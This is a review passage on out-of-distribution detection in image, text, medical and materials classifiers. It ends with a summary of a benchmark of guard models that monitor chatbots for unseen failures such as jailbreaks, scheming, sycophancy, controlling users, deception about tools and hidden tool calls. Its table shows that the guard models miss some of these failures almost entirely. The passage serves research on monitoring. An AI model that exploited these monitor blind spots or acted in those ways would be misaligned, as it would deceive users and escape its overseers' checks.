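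A developer would like to predict from the classifier alone how well a given detector will work with it. One possible predictor is neural collapse, the tendency of features to gather at their class means as training goes on. In full collapse, the features of each class shrink to a point, the class means sit at equal distances from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another, and each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.

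A common measure of the first part compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse and C is the number of classes. Take two classes on a line, huskies centred at 1 and malamutes at −1, so the variance between classes is 1. If each breed has a variance of 0.04, NC1 is 0.02. If each has a variance of 1, the breeds overlap and NC1 is 0.5.

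Collapse brings logits and distances closer together. Write $m_k=\mu_k-\mu$ for a class mean measured from the overall mean μ, and suppose every $m_k$ has the same length r. If the weights line up with these means, and the biases do too, the logits are $z_k = a\,m_k^\top(h-\mu)$ for some positive constant a. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu\rVert^2 + r^2 - \frac{2}{a}z_k$$

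Under neural collapse, the nearest class mean is always the predicted class, and an unscaled distance score combines the top logit with only the features' distance from the overall mean. The score can therefore still separate a wolf image from a husky image with the same top logit if their features lie at different distances from that mean. With less collapse, the features also vary in ways that the class means don't describe, and different distance scores can weight that variation differently.

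The 2026 revision of *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested whether collapse predicts which detectors work best. It compared 20 detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a ViT fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. Many detectors performed almost equally well, so the study reports groups of statistically indistinguishable leading detectors.

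On VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit performed best on the nearest OOD sets. On more distant sets, the best detectors used the geometry of the features. Examples are CTM, which uses cosine similarity, and fDBD, which measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. On the ViT, no family of detectors dominated the nearest sets, and most of the best detectors on more distant sets measured the part of the features that a low-dimensional reconstruction leaves out, as ViM does.

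The study uses "near" more loosely than the rest of the literature. It uses CLIP to sort its OOD sets, which contain scenes, house numbers and textures, by distance from the training data. All of these sets would be far-OOD for CIFAR in most benchmarks, so the results don't show which score best separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

Still, models with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.68 across training methods. CTM did better when collapse was tight and the weights matched the class means, and fDBD did better when the weights had diverged from the means.

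The study then trained a predictor on only the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18 classifiers. Compared with always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice, the shortlists reduced the average performance gap to the best available detector by 51% for the nearest OOD data and 84% for the farthest.

These improvements overstate what a developer would gain. The shortlists contained four to seven detectors on average, and the study scored each shortlist by its best detector but compared it with CTM alone. A developer would still have to pick one detector from the list without OOD data. The predictor also received the OOD group (near, mid or far) as an input, which nobody knows in advance. Both networks were convolutional, so it is unclear whether the prediction carries over to transformers.

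### GradNorm on fine-tuned transformers

According to the same study, weaker collapse favours gradient-based scores, and its fine-tuned ViTs were less collapsed than its convolutional networks. This conflicts less than it seems to with GradNorm's results on ImageNet transformers, where it did no better than chance, because ordinary GradNorm was among the leading detectors on the study's ViT only once, with a TinyImageNet classifier and the most remote OOD data.

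Its better results came after a change to the features. The modified detector replaces a new input's features by

$$\hat h = \mu_c + P_cP_c^\top(h-\mu_c)$$

where c is the predicted class and the columns of $P_c$ are the main principal components of its training features. This projection improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons on the ViT and raised its appearances in leading groups from one to four.

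The feature norm, a sum of absolute values, probably causes GradNorm's errors on transformers, and the projection may help by shrinking it. Suppose the husky mean is (3, 3, 0) and huskies vary only along (1, 1, 0). A wolf at (3, 3, 4) has a sum of 10 where a typical husky has 6, so its feature norm wrongly raises its score. The projection moves the wolf to (3, 3, 0), which lowers its sum to 6 but also makes it identical to a typical husky. The projection can therefore correct a reversed ranking without adding any information that identifies near-OOD inputs. The study doesn't test this explanation. Its results are compatible with GradNorm's failure on ImageNet because they mostly concern a different score on easier data.

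### Mahalanobis scores across pre-trained backbones

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) examines the same question in larger transformers with various kinds of pre-training. The table gives some of the results for standard ViTs and for DeiT3, a family with its own training recipe. The figures are FPR95 averaged over the two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets for ImageNet, and lower is better. "Pre-trained" means the network was trained first on the larger ImageNet and then on ImageNet-1K.

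| Detector | ViT, ImageNet-1K only | ViT, pre-trained | Large ViT, pre-trained | DeiT3, ImageNet-1K only | DeiT3, pre-trained | Large DeiT3, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.5% | 53.7% | 44.8% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| MaxLogit | 50.4% | 40.7% | 29.8% | 59.2% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| KNN | 50.0% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 47.5% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| ViM | 53.0% | 36.1% | 25.0% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 39.7% |
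| Mahalanobis, radially scaled | 45.5% | 35.8% | 25.3% | 43.2% | 35.5% | 33.4% |

Pre-training and larger model size improved every detector on the ViTs. On DeiT3, they made logit-based detectors worse and feature-based detectors better. MaxLogit beat KNN on the large ViT but trailed it by 30 points on the large DeiT3, so logit-based detectors fail on some transformers but not all.

On NINCO alone, relative Mahalanobis outperformed the plain version in most cases, with the largest gains on networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet dataset but never fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Some of these networks matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of detection performance, since networks that were over ten points more accurate than others often detected no better.

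Janiak and colleagues looked for an explanation in two properties of the ID features. The first, m, is the number of directions in which features vary within a small neighbourhood. The second, |s|, is how steeply the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have a lower FPR95 for all the Mahalanobis variants. For example, a network with m = 40 and |s| = 0.6 (a product of 24) would be expected to have a lower FPR95 than one with m = 20 and |s| = 1.5 (a product of 30), despite its higher m.

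The product is useful for choosing among networks because it requires no OOD images. The evidence for it is a correlation across a set of public models. Neither property alone was enough to explain the results.

The radial scaling in the table puts the product to work. It divides each feature vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0 the vectors don't change, and with β = 1 they all get length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, a vector of length 4 gets length 2. The method picks β for each network from the product m|s| on ID data. The best β varied with both the network and the dataset, which is a reason not to assume that full normalisation works in every case.

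The most useful directions also differed between networks. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the scores with only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. A ViT pre-trained on the larger ImageNet did best mainly with the low-variance ones. Some networks needed only a few directions, while others needed nearly all of them. The earlier disagreement over whether to favour high- or low-variance directions may therefore partly reflect the choice of network.

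### What larger models have changed

The hope that pre-training would solve near-OOD detection goes back to Fort and colleagues in 2021. According to Janiak and colleagues' summary, pre-trained vision transformers and CLIP performed strongly on near-OOD data, and improved markedly when given a few images from the outlier classes or even just the class names. This extra information helps only with unseen classes that someone can list beforehand.

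Larger models have since made some near-OOD sets much easier, but they have not solved the problem. EVA02-L improved detection much less on the unseen classes in ImageNet's validation set than on NINCO, and even with DINOv2's features, an oracle with access to labels made errors on ImageNet-OOD.

Some of the progress may also come from pre-training on the "unseen" classes. SSB-hard's categories come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pre-trained on that dataset has probably learned to classify many of them before its final training on 1,000 classes. For this reason, *One Model, Many Behaviors* used only models trained on ImageNet-1K. For a developer whose unseen classes really are new, results from networks without such pre-training are the safer guide.

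## Benchmark errors that look like detector failures

Some reported detector failures are labelling errors in the benchmark. A detector is marked wrong for correctly accepting an in-distribution image if the benchmark labels that image OOD. This happens when images labelled OOD contain objects from the training classes, or when a training class is itself labelled OOD. Scores are usually too high, however, when new classes are photographed in an unfamiliar style, because a detector can flag an image for its style and be credited with detecting the new class.

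### Known objects in the OOD images

Suppose some photographs in an out-of-distribution set of wolves also show a husky. Husky is one of the breed classifier's classes, so a good detector should accept these photographs, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as a miss.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets and ignored the unclear ones. Sometimes a whole class overlaps with ImageNet, as "hayfield" in the Places set does with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases an ImageNet object appears incidentally, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky". Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared the full test sets with the cleaned samples from this audit, using EVA02-L and the best of their 21 detectors for each set.

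| Test set | Images with known objects | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
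| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 22.6% | 12.2% |

Cleaning almost halved the average failure rate. Each cleaned sample has only 151 to 383 images, so the 24.0% for SSB-hard is uncertain by plus or minus about six points. Mahalanobis++ alone accepted 12.2% of all 2,715 cleaned images, so the low average doesn't seem to come from choosing a different detector for each set.

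Much of the failure on the hard sets remains when only genuine OOD images are counted. About a quarter of those in SSB-hard still passed as in-distribution, as did 65.0% of the verified unseen-class images from ImageNet's own validation set.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. With a ViT on Places, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 59.5% for MSP and 58.3% for Mahalanobis. After cleaning, the rates were 39.9% and 32.0%, so the gap widened from about one point to about eight. The figures imply that both detectors accepted roughly three quarters of the images with known objects, which hid most of the difference between them.

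Such errors can make a better classifier score below a worse one. In one OOD image, a ViT confidently recognised oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and classified the flying fox in the foreground as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image as OOD. The benchmark counted this as a success for the ResNet-50 and a failure for the ViT.

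Consider an ideal detector that flags every genuine OOD image and accepts 95% of images with known objects. If a share c of the test set contains known objects, its measured failure rate is

$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,c$$

This gives 56.5% on Places and 39.5% on SSB-hard. On nine of the eleven full sets, the best measured rate in the table is lower than the ideal detector's. The detectors with those rates must therefore have rejected many images of known objects, which the benchmark counted as correct.

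Correcting for these errors could raise AUROC substantially, but the likely increase is smaller. If the SSB-hard images that contain known objects ranked exactly like ID images, MSP's 72.1% AUROC with a ResNet-50 would correspond to about 88% on the genuine OOD images. But with EVA02-L, cleaning SSB-hard raised the best AUROC only from 92.7% to 94.4%, possibly because pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped it separate classes that overlap under ImageNet-1K's definitions.

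Rabinowitz and colleagues cited the audit and tested on the two cleanest sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, but both are far-OOD. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses SSB-hard as a near-OOD set. NINCO solves the contamination problem by inspection, but *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that pre-trained models may already have seen similar images, which would make detectors look better than they are. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested for this by comparing NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K to those that don't. The effect of pre-training on the results did not differ substantially between the two groups.

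The ID images can be wrong too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images show no object from its 1,000 classes. The threshold is set to reject 5% of the ID images, so if a detector correctly flagged all of these, they would account for most of its rejections. The threshold would then accept 98.8% of the genuine ID images, and more OOD images would pass. The real effect is probably smaller, because Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed only 1.3% of the validation images as OOD and detectors miss most of those.

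### A trained class labelled OOD

Balachandran found a more drastic error while testing a detector on scanned office documents. The detector applied the Mahalanobis score to the 77 numbers that record a model's response to disabled attention heads. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. The investigation went as follows:

1. An oracle separated memos from the other documents perfectly in all five runs, using the same 77 numbers. The information was there, but the detector ranked it backwards. Detectors on the model's ordinary embedding also did badly, with 55.5% for Mahalanobis and 63.4% for KNN.
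2. The model turned out to have been trained on memos. Their training documents were also in the ID reference data, the examples from which the detector learns what is normal. The detector was right to treat memos as familiar.
3. Balachandran kept the model and the reference data but replaced the memos with advertisements, a class the model had never seen. AUROC rose to 93.6%.
4. Finally, Balachandran removed memos from both the training data and the reference data, retrained the model and tested it on memos again. AUROC was 91.1%.

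A leak of this kind doesn't always reverse the ranking. Suppose a classifier has K trained classes of equal size, and a benchmark labels each of them OOD in turn while the detector stays the same. For any two classes, the probabilities that each outscores the other add up to 100%, counting ties as half, so the K AUROCs average exactly 50%. Classes near the centre of the reference data fall below that average, and classes at the edge rise above it. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 25.1% for one leaked class and 72.9% for cats.

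Balachandran proposed a test for leaks that needs no retraining. It flags a possible leak if the oracle reaches an AUROC of at least 95% while the better of Mahalanobis and KNN stays below 65%. The reasoning is that a model can easily separate a class it was trained on, whereas an unseen class that the detectors separate poorly is usually harder for the oracle too. Balachandran tried the test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

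| OOD class | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained class, left in the reference data | 20 | 18 |
| The same class and model, with the class removed from the reference data | 20 | 0 |
| House numbers or textures | 8 | 0 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 4 | 1 |

The test flagged 18 of the 20 leaks (its sensitivity) and correctly left 31 of the 32 clean cases unflagged (its specificity). Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cats, one on each architecture. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. In that case the oracle reached 95.3% and the best detector 63.5%, both within two points of the cut-offs.

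The specificity of 31 out of 32 is less impressive for near-OOD data than it looks. In 20 of the clean cases, the model had still been trained on the supposedly unseen class, so its features probably separated that class more clearly than they would a new one. Only the four cases in the last row involve near-OOD classes from outside the training set, and the test raised a false alarm on one of them. The test was also unreliable on the leak that inspired it. It raised an alarm in only two of five runs on the document model's ordinary embedding, the recommended place to run it.

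Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of model and OOD dataset. The only alarm came from the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair again, but that pair's reference data contained no trained class, so the audit found no leaks.

STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so a good detector should accept most STL-10 images. But Balachandran counts STL-10 as near-OOD, so rejecting those images raises a detector's score. The best detectors separated the two datasets with AUROCs of 80.3% and 76.7%, probably by responding mostly to how the images look.

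Leaked classes can explain very little of the near-OOD problem. Standard benchmarks avoid the error by taking their OOD images from separate datasets and fitting detectors only to ID training data. Detectors still fell short of the oracle in most of Balachandran's corrected tests. The audit did not cover ImageNet's near-OOD sets, and all the detectors it used measure distance from reference data. Logit scores use no reference data, but a leak would probably distort them too, because the classifier has learned to predict the leaked class with confidence.

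An AUROC below 50% doesn't prove that there is a leak either. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, removed one class at a time from three image datasets, fitted detectors to the remaining classes and then treated the removed class as the anomaly. No leak was possible, yet 43% of the AUROCs fell below 50% on CIFAR-10 pixels, compared with 3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The rate was higher where the classes overlapped more. On average, 76% of a CIFAR-10 image's nearest neighbours belonged to another class, compared with 24% for Fashion-MNIST. These detectors used raw pixels or the codes of an autoencoder, so the percentages don't apply to a trained classifier's features.

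### New classes that also look different

A test set can contain only genuine OOD images and still measure the wrong thing. If all the huskies are colour photographs and all the wolves are pencil drawings, a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising drawings rather than wolves. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) criticises OOD benchmarks for not specifying which kind of shift they are meant to test.

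ImageNet-OOD tries to isolate new classes. Yang and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K and removed classes in stages:

- They dropped the 1,000 ID classes and all their ancestors and descendants in the WordNet tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream".
- They dropped every kind of organism, because WordNet's biological categories are inconsistent. "Herbivore", for example, is not listed as an ancestor of "cattle".
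- They replaced each ID class with the broadest category that still separates it from the others, which settles cases like the cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier: it no longer counts as new.
- They spent 20 hours choosing 637 of the remaining classes by hand, avoiding pairs such as violin and viola that are hard to tell apart in photographs. A six-hour review then removed mislabelled images.

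This makes the labels much more reliable, but it also removes many of the hardest near-OOD cases. For example, ImageNet-OOD cannot include wolves because it excludes organisms. The set resembles ImageNet mainly in the style and origin of its images.

The advantage of complex detectors over MSP almost disappeared on this set. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Lead over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Lead over MSP |
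|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | | 79.8% | |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | +3.3 | 80.5% | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6% | +3.0 | 79.9% | +0.1 |
| ViM | 88.9% | +4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| ASH | 90.1% | +5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |

OpenImage-O comes from a different collection, so part of the earlier advantage may have come from how the images look. But it also contains different classes, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

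The same paper provides more direct evidence in other experiments, which used artistic renderings of known classes as the ID images and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD images. MSP had an AUROC of 48.0%, energy 38.9% and ViM 35.9%. All three tended to rank a painting of a known object below a photograph of an unknown one, and the more complex scores, energy and ViM, did so more often. ASH, at 46.2%, came closer to MSP than they did. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* also found that a version of ASH performed best among the methods it compared when known classes with a changed appearance counted as ID.

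Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on untrained networks, for which no image is in or out of distribution. The detectors still flagged blurred images and accepted noisy ones, but they performed near chance on ImageNet-OOD.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to sort ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of semantic distance from ImageNet-1K and eight levels of difference in appearance. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic distance to the largest and changed little with appearance. Part of that rise probably comes from contamination, because the lowest semantic levels include images that arguably show known classes. For example, they include "African bush elephant", while ImageNet-1K already has "African elephant".

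The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Appearance varies little within ImageNet-21K, while Yang and colleagues used paintings and sketches. When Long and colleagues generated images in extreme styles such as paper cut-outs, many detectors flagged the more unusual styles more easily.

GradNorm was an outlier in their results, with an AUROC that rose by only 1.3 points per semantic level, compared with 5.6 for MSP and 6.6 for KNN. Yet on a ResNet-50, GradNorm scores 17 points higher on the usual far-OOD sets than on the near ones. Those far sets come from other image collections, so some of its far-OOD success may come from detecting differences in appearance rather than new classes.

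### Checking a reported collapse

The quickest way to check for a benchmark error is to look at other detectors' results on the same classifier and images, because a faulty test set should affect most of them. Every distance detector did badly with the leaked memos. On ConvNeXt-B, GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC was 40.6%, while MSP reached 78.3% on the same images, which suggests that the problem is with GradNorm rather than the benchmark.

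Known objects among the OOD images pull the AUROC towards 50%, so they are a poor explanation for a value far below 50%, such as GradNorm's 15.6% with ConvNeXt-B on the far-OOD sets. A leaked class or a score with the wrong sign can produce a value that low.

Comparing the OOD class names with the classifier's training labels and the detector's reference data can show whether a class has leaked. Removing a suspect class from the reference data and refitting the detector takes little computation. If the AUROC then rises sharply, retraining the classifier without that class gives a reliable figure.

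Class names don't show whether an image has an orange in the background, so someone has to look at a few hundred of the accepted images, or rerun the detector on NINCO or the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released. The detector should also be tested on known classes in an unfamiliar style. If it flags drawings of huskies as often as drawings of wolves, a high AUROC on the wolf drawings isn't evidence that it can recognise a new class, and a much lower AUROC on ordinary wolf photographs may be the more accurate result.

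## Failures on text, medical images and materials

Most of the failure rates so far come from classifiers of everyday photographs. Researchers have also tested the same kinds of detectors on text, medical images, crystals and chatbot conversations, but "near" means something different in almost every test. The OOD inputs in some tests belong to new classes, as wolves do for the breed classifier, while those in others belong to known classes and only look different.

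### Text

Li and colleagues tested logit scores on BART, a language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BART classified 96.3% of the ID test pairs correctly. The OOD pairs came from SNLI, which consists of image captions, and from QNLI, which was adapted from questions about Wikipedia text. FPR95 in the table is the share of OOD pairs accepted as ID.

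| OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

The paper's main text puts the QNLI rates above 92%, which conflicts with its own table.

Logit scores do no better than a random score on SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so the correct label for every caption pair is one of the classifier's classes. This is covariate shift, and a detector of new classes should accept such pairs. The result shows that logit scores fail to detect a change of source, but it doesn't show that they miss new classes.

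QNLI is a fairer test because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The logit scores detected only 12% to 17% of the OOD pairs here. BART was evidently often confident about which of its three labels fitted a pair, and this low label uncertainty again gave OOD pairs scores typical of in-distribution inputs.

Balachandran's newsgroup experiment uses "near" in the strict sense of an unseen class from the same collection. The classifier was a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on the 20 Newsgroups collection without its Mac hardware group. Detectors fitted without OOD labels had AUROCs of only 51% to 60% on the missing group, far below the oracle's 88.2%. The oracle's score is itself too low to suggest a leaked class. The full collection also has a PC hardware group, so much of the vocabulary in the Mac posts was probably familiar.

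Withheld classes were easier to detect in the same study's tests on scanned office documents, where plain Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 91.4% on unseen forms and 86.2% on unseen scientific documents. None of these detectors used logits, so the newsgroup result shows that feature scores can be weak on text too, but it isn't evidence about logit scores.

### Medical images

Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, found that distance scores were a less safe choice than logit scores for medical use, even though logit scores can be overconfident. They trained a model on retinal photographs (the RFMiD dataset), skin lesions (ISIC2019) and colorectal tissue (NCT-CRC). To imitate the long tail of rare diseases, they gave the most common class in each training set 50 times as many images as the rarest. These are the AUROCs of different scores on the trained model.

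| Score | Retina | Skin | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9% | 85.2% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 85.1% |
| MaxLogit | 86.9% | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 71.5% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| KNN | 69.8% | 69.9% | 72.3% |

MSP beats KNN by 21 points on the retina, but the model is unusual. Anudeep and Sundaresan trained it with ImageNet photographs as labelled outliers. Its classifiers have an extra class for outliers, and a separate output is trained only to distinguish medical images from ImageNet photographs. The model's own OOD score averages the outlier probabilities from both. The MSP result is labelled "ours" and almost equals the model's main result of 91.1%, so it probably uses these outlier probabilities, which ordinary MSP doesn't have. KNN and Mahalanobis measure only distance from the training data.

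The AUROCs also appear to be averages over five kinds of OOD image. For the retina, the model's main results break down as follows.

| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen eye conditions in the same kind of photograph | 59.9% | 91.2% |
| Known conditions with blur, noise and other corruptions | 95.8% | 13.9% |
| Ultra-wide-field photographs of the retina | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 100.0% | 0.0% |
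| Everyday photographs | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Anudeep and Sundaresan apply "near-OOD" to the wide-field photographs and the cross-sectional scans, which differ from the training images in equipment or technique. Only the images in the first row are near-OOD in the sense of belonging to an unseen class. The model flagged ten of those 113 images (about 9%), when a random score would flag 5%. The detection rate for unseen classes was 5% on skin images and 16% on tissue images.

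The averages can't show whether MSP beats KNN on unseen diseases. KNN could have an AUROC of 70% on them, ten points above the model's own score, and still average 69.8% if it scored about the same on the other four kinds of image.

The skin result is also in doubt because the published class list includes melanoma among both the trained and the unseen classes. One of the two entries may be a misprint for squamous cell carcinoma, the only one of ISIC2019's eight categories missing from the list. If not, the test counts a trained class as OOD, which by itself would pull the AUROC towards 50%.

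The near-perfect results on everyday photographs are probably due largely to the ImageNet outliers. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues found that FPR95 could exceed 50% for ordinary classifiers trained on narrow datasets, even on images from a completely different domain.

### Visual similarity and semantic closeness

An ordinary retinal photograph of an unseen eye disease is close to the training data in both meaning and appearance, whereas a cross-sectional scan of a known disease is close in meaning but looks completely different. Detecting these inputs requires different information, and a detector can succeed on one and fail on the other. In tests by Yang and colleagues, for example, DINOv2's features worked well on images from other domains but poorly on unseen classes from the same domain.

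Visual similarity can even make detection easier. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks of skin images, chest X-rays and industrial parts. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

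In the skin tests, the classifier separated benign from malignant lesions, and the OOD images contained ink marks or colour charts that were absent from the training images. Most detectors did better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesion. For example, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink than on black ink.

The chest X-ray experiment is the best evidence that the trained task causes this. The classifier was trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray. Anthony and colleagues added a small square at a random position in each test image and varied its brightness. With the normal classifier, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new classifiers, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares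 than for the darkest. The squares covered the same share of the image in both cases, so their visibility to a person can't explain the reversal.

In this study, "near-OOD" means that an artefact is hard to detect. Most of the tests involve covariate shift, since a benign lesion with ink beside it is still benign. Such an image can still be worth flagging, because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points. But the study does not measure the ability to recognise a new disease.

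This also resolves an apparent conflict with the wolf example. A wolf is hard to detect because it shares the features that identify a husky. Red ink shares a colour with skin lesions but has none of the other features of either class.

Anthony and colleagues report that changing to a dissimilar colour lowered AUROC by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. They count every score that uses the output or the last features as confidence-based, including ASH, GradNorm and ViM. Despite its smaller drop, this group does not have higher average AUROCs in the published results for a ResNet-18.

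| Artefact | 17 feature-based detectors | 13 confidence-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour charts, similar colour | 82% | 62% |
| Colour charts, dissimilar colour | 80% | 60% |
| Ink, similar colour | 75% | 72% |
| Ink, dissimilar colour | 63% | 71% |

On colour charts, both groups of detectors lost about two points, and the feature-based group stayed 20 points ahead. On ink, the feature-based group went from slightly ahead to eight points behind. The ranking of the two groups therefore depends on the artefact and its colour. All these values are optimistic because they use each detector's best settings, out of 3,795 configurations in total.

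The proposed explanation is that a large change of colour may add little to the Mahalanobis distance because it gives little weight to feature directions with high variance in the training data. In one early layer, the directions that distinguished similar from dissimilar ink tended to be these high-variance ones. The rank correlation was moderate (0.47), but it agrees with Balachandran's finding that high-variance directions held most of the difference between ID and OOD data.

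### Materials

*MOOD* (Materials Out-of-Distribution Detection; Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) covers tests of 15 detectors on graph neural networks that predict properties of crystals. These networks represent atoms as points linked to their neighbours. Each test divided a dataset by composition or structure, for example into carbides and other materials, and withheld the smaller group as OOD. The benchmark does not label OOD inputs as near or far, but the withheld materials always come from the same dataset as the ID ones.

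Across 264 combinations of property, network and withheld group, every detector had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance (50%). The best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training material, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%.

The networks perform regression, outputting a single number such as a refractive index, so they have no class logits and no uncertainty between labels. The explanation for overconfident logit scores therefore does not apply to them. All 15 detectors scored the features, so Yu and colleagues also trained an oracle on the same features.

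| Predicted property | Oracle | Cosine similarity | Mean of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Shear modulus | 60.0% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Formation energy | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9% | 50.6% | 50.2% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the first two properties to the detectors and those on the other three to features that do not capture the difference. The table supports the second conclusion better than the first. On the first two properties, cosine similarity was only 3 to 4 points behind the oracle, less than the 5-point gap they require to attribute a failure to the detectors. The oracle's averages also combine very different results. Its AUROC was close to 100% for some withheld groups, but it was significantly better than chance in only 32 of the 116 tests on these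 two properties.

The contrast between the two elastic properties is odd, because shear modulus and bulk modulus both measure stiffness and both tasks use the same collection of crystals. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from density and average bond stiffness, without keeping details of composition. That could explain a weaker signal. But it is still surprising that a network given the elements as input would keep no usable trace of whether a crystal is an oxide or a carbide, so the result needs an independent check.

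Failing to detect these materials isn't always harmful. In 111 of the 264 tests, the network's predictions were no worse on the OOD materials than on the ID ones. In the other 153, detection tended to improve as the OOD predictions got worse. For cosine similarity, AUROC was about 18 points higher with each doubling of the OOD error relative to the ID error, although this relationship explained less than half of the variation.

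### Monitoring language models

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces an unrelated benchmark also named MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. It tests guard models, which read a chatbot's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Commercial guard models have already seen most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set.

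They combined the guard model with two OOD detectors. One computes the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's internal activations from those of safe training conversations. The other uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The combined score adds the OOD score to the guard's, giving the OOD score the largest weight that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations.

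The threshold is stricter than in the image tests. It flags only 1% of safe ID conversations, so a random score would catch only 1% of unsafe ones. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

| Unforeseen failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
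| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

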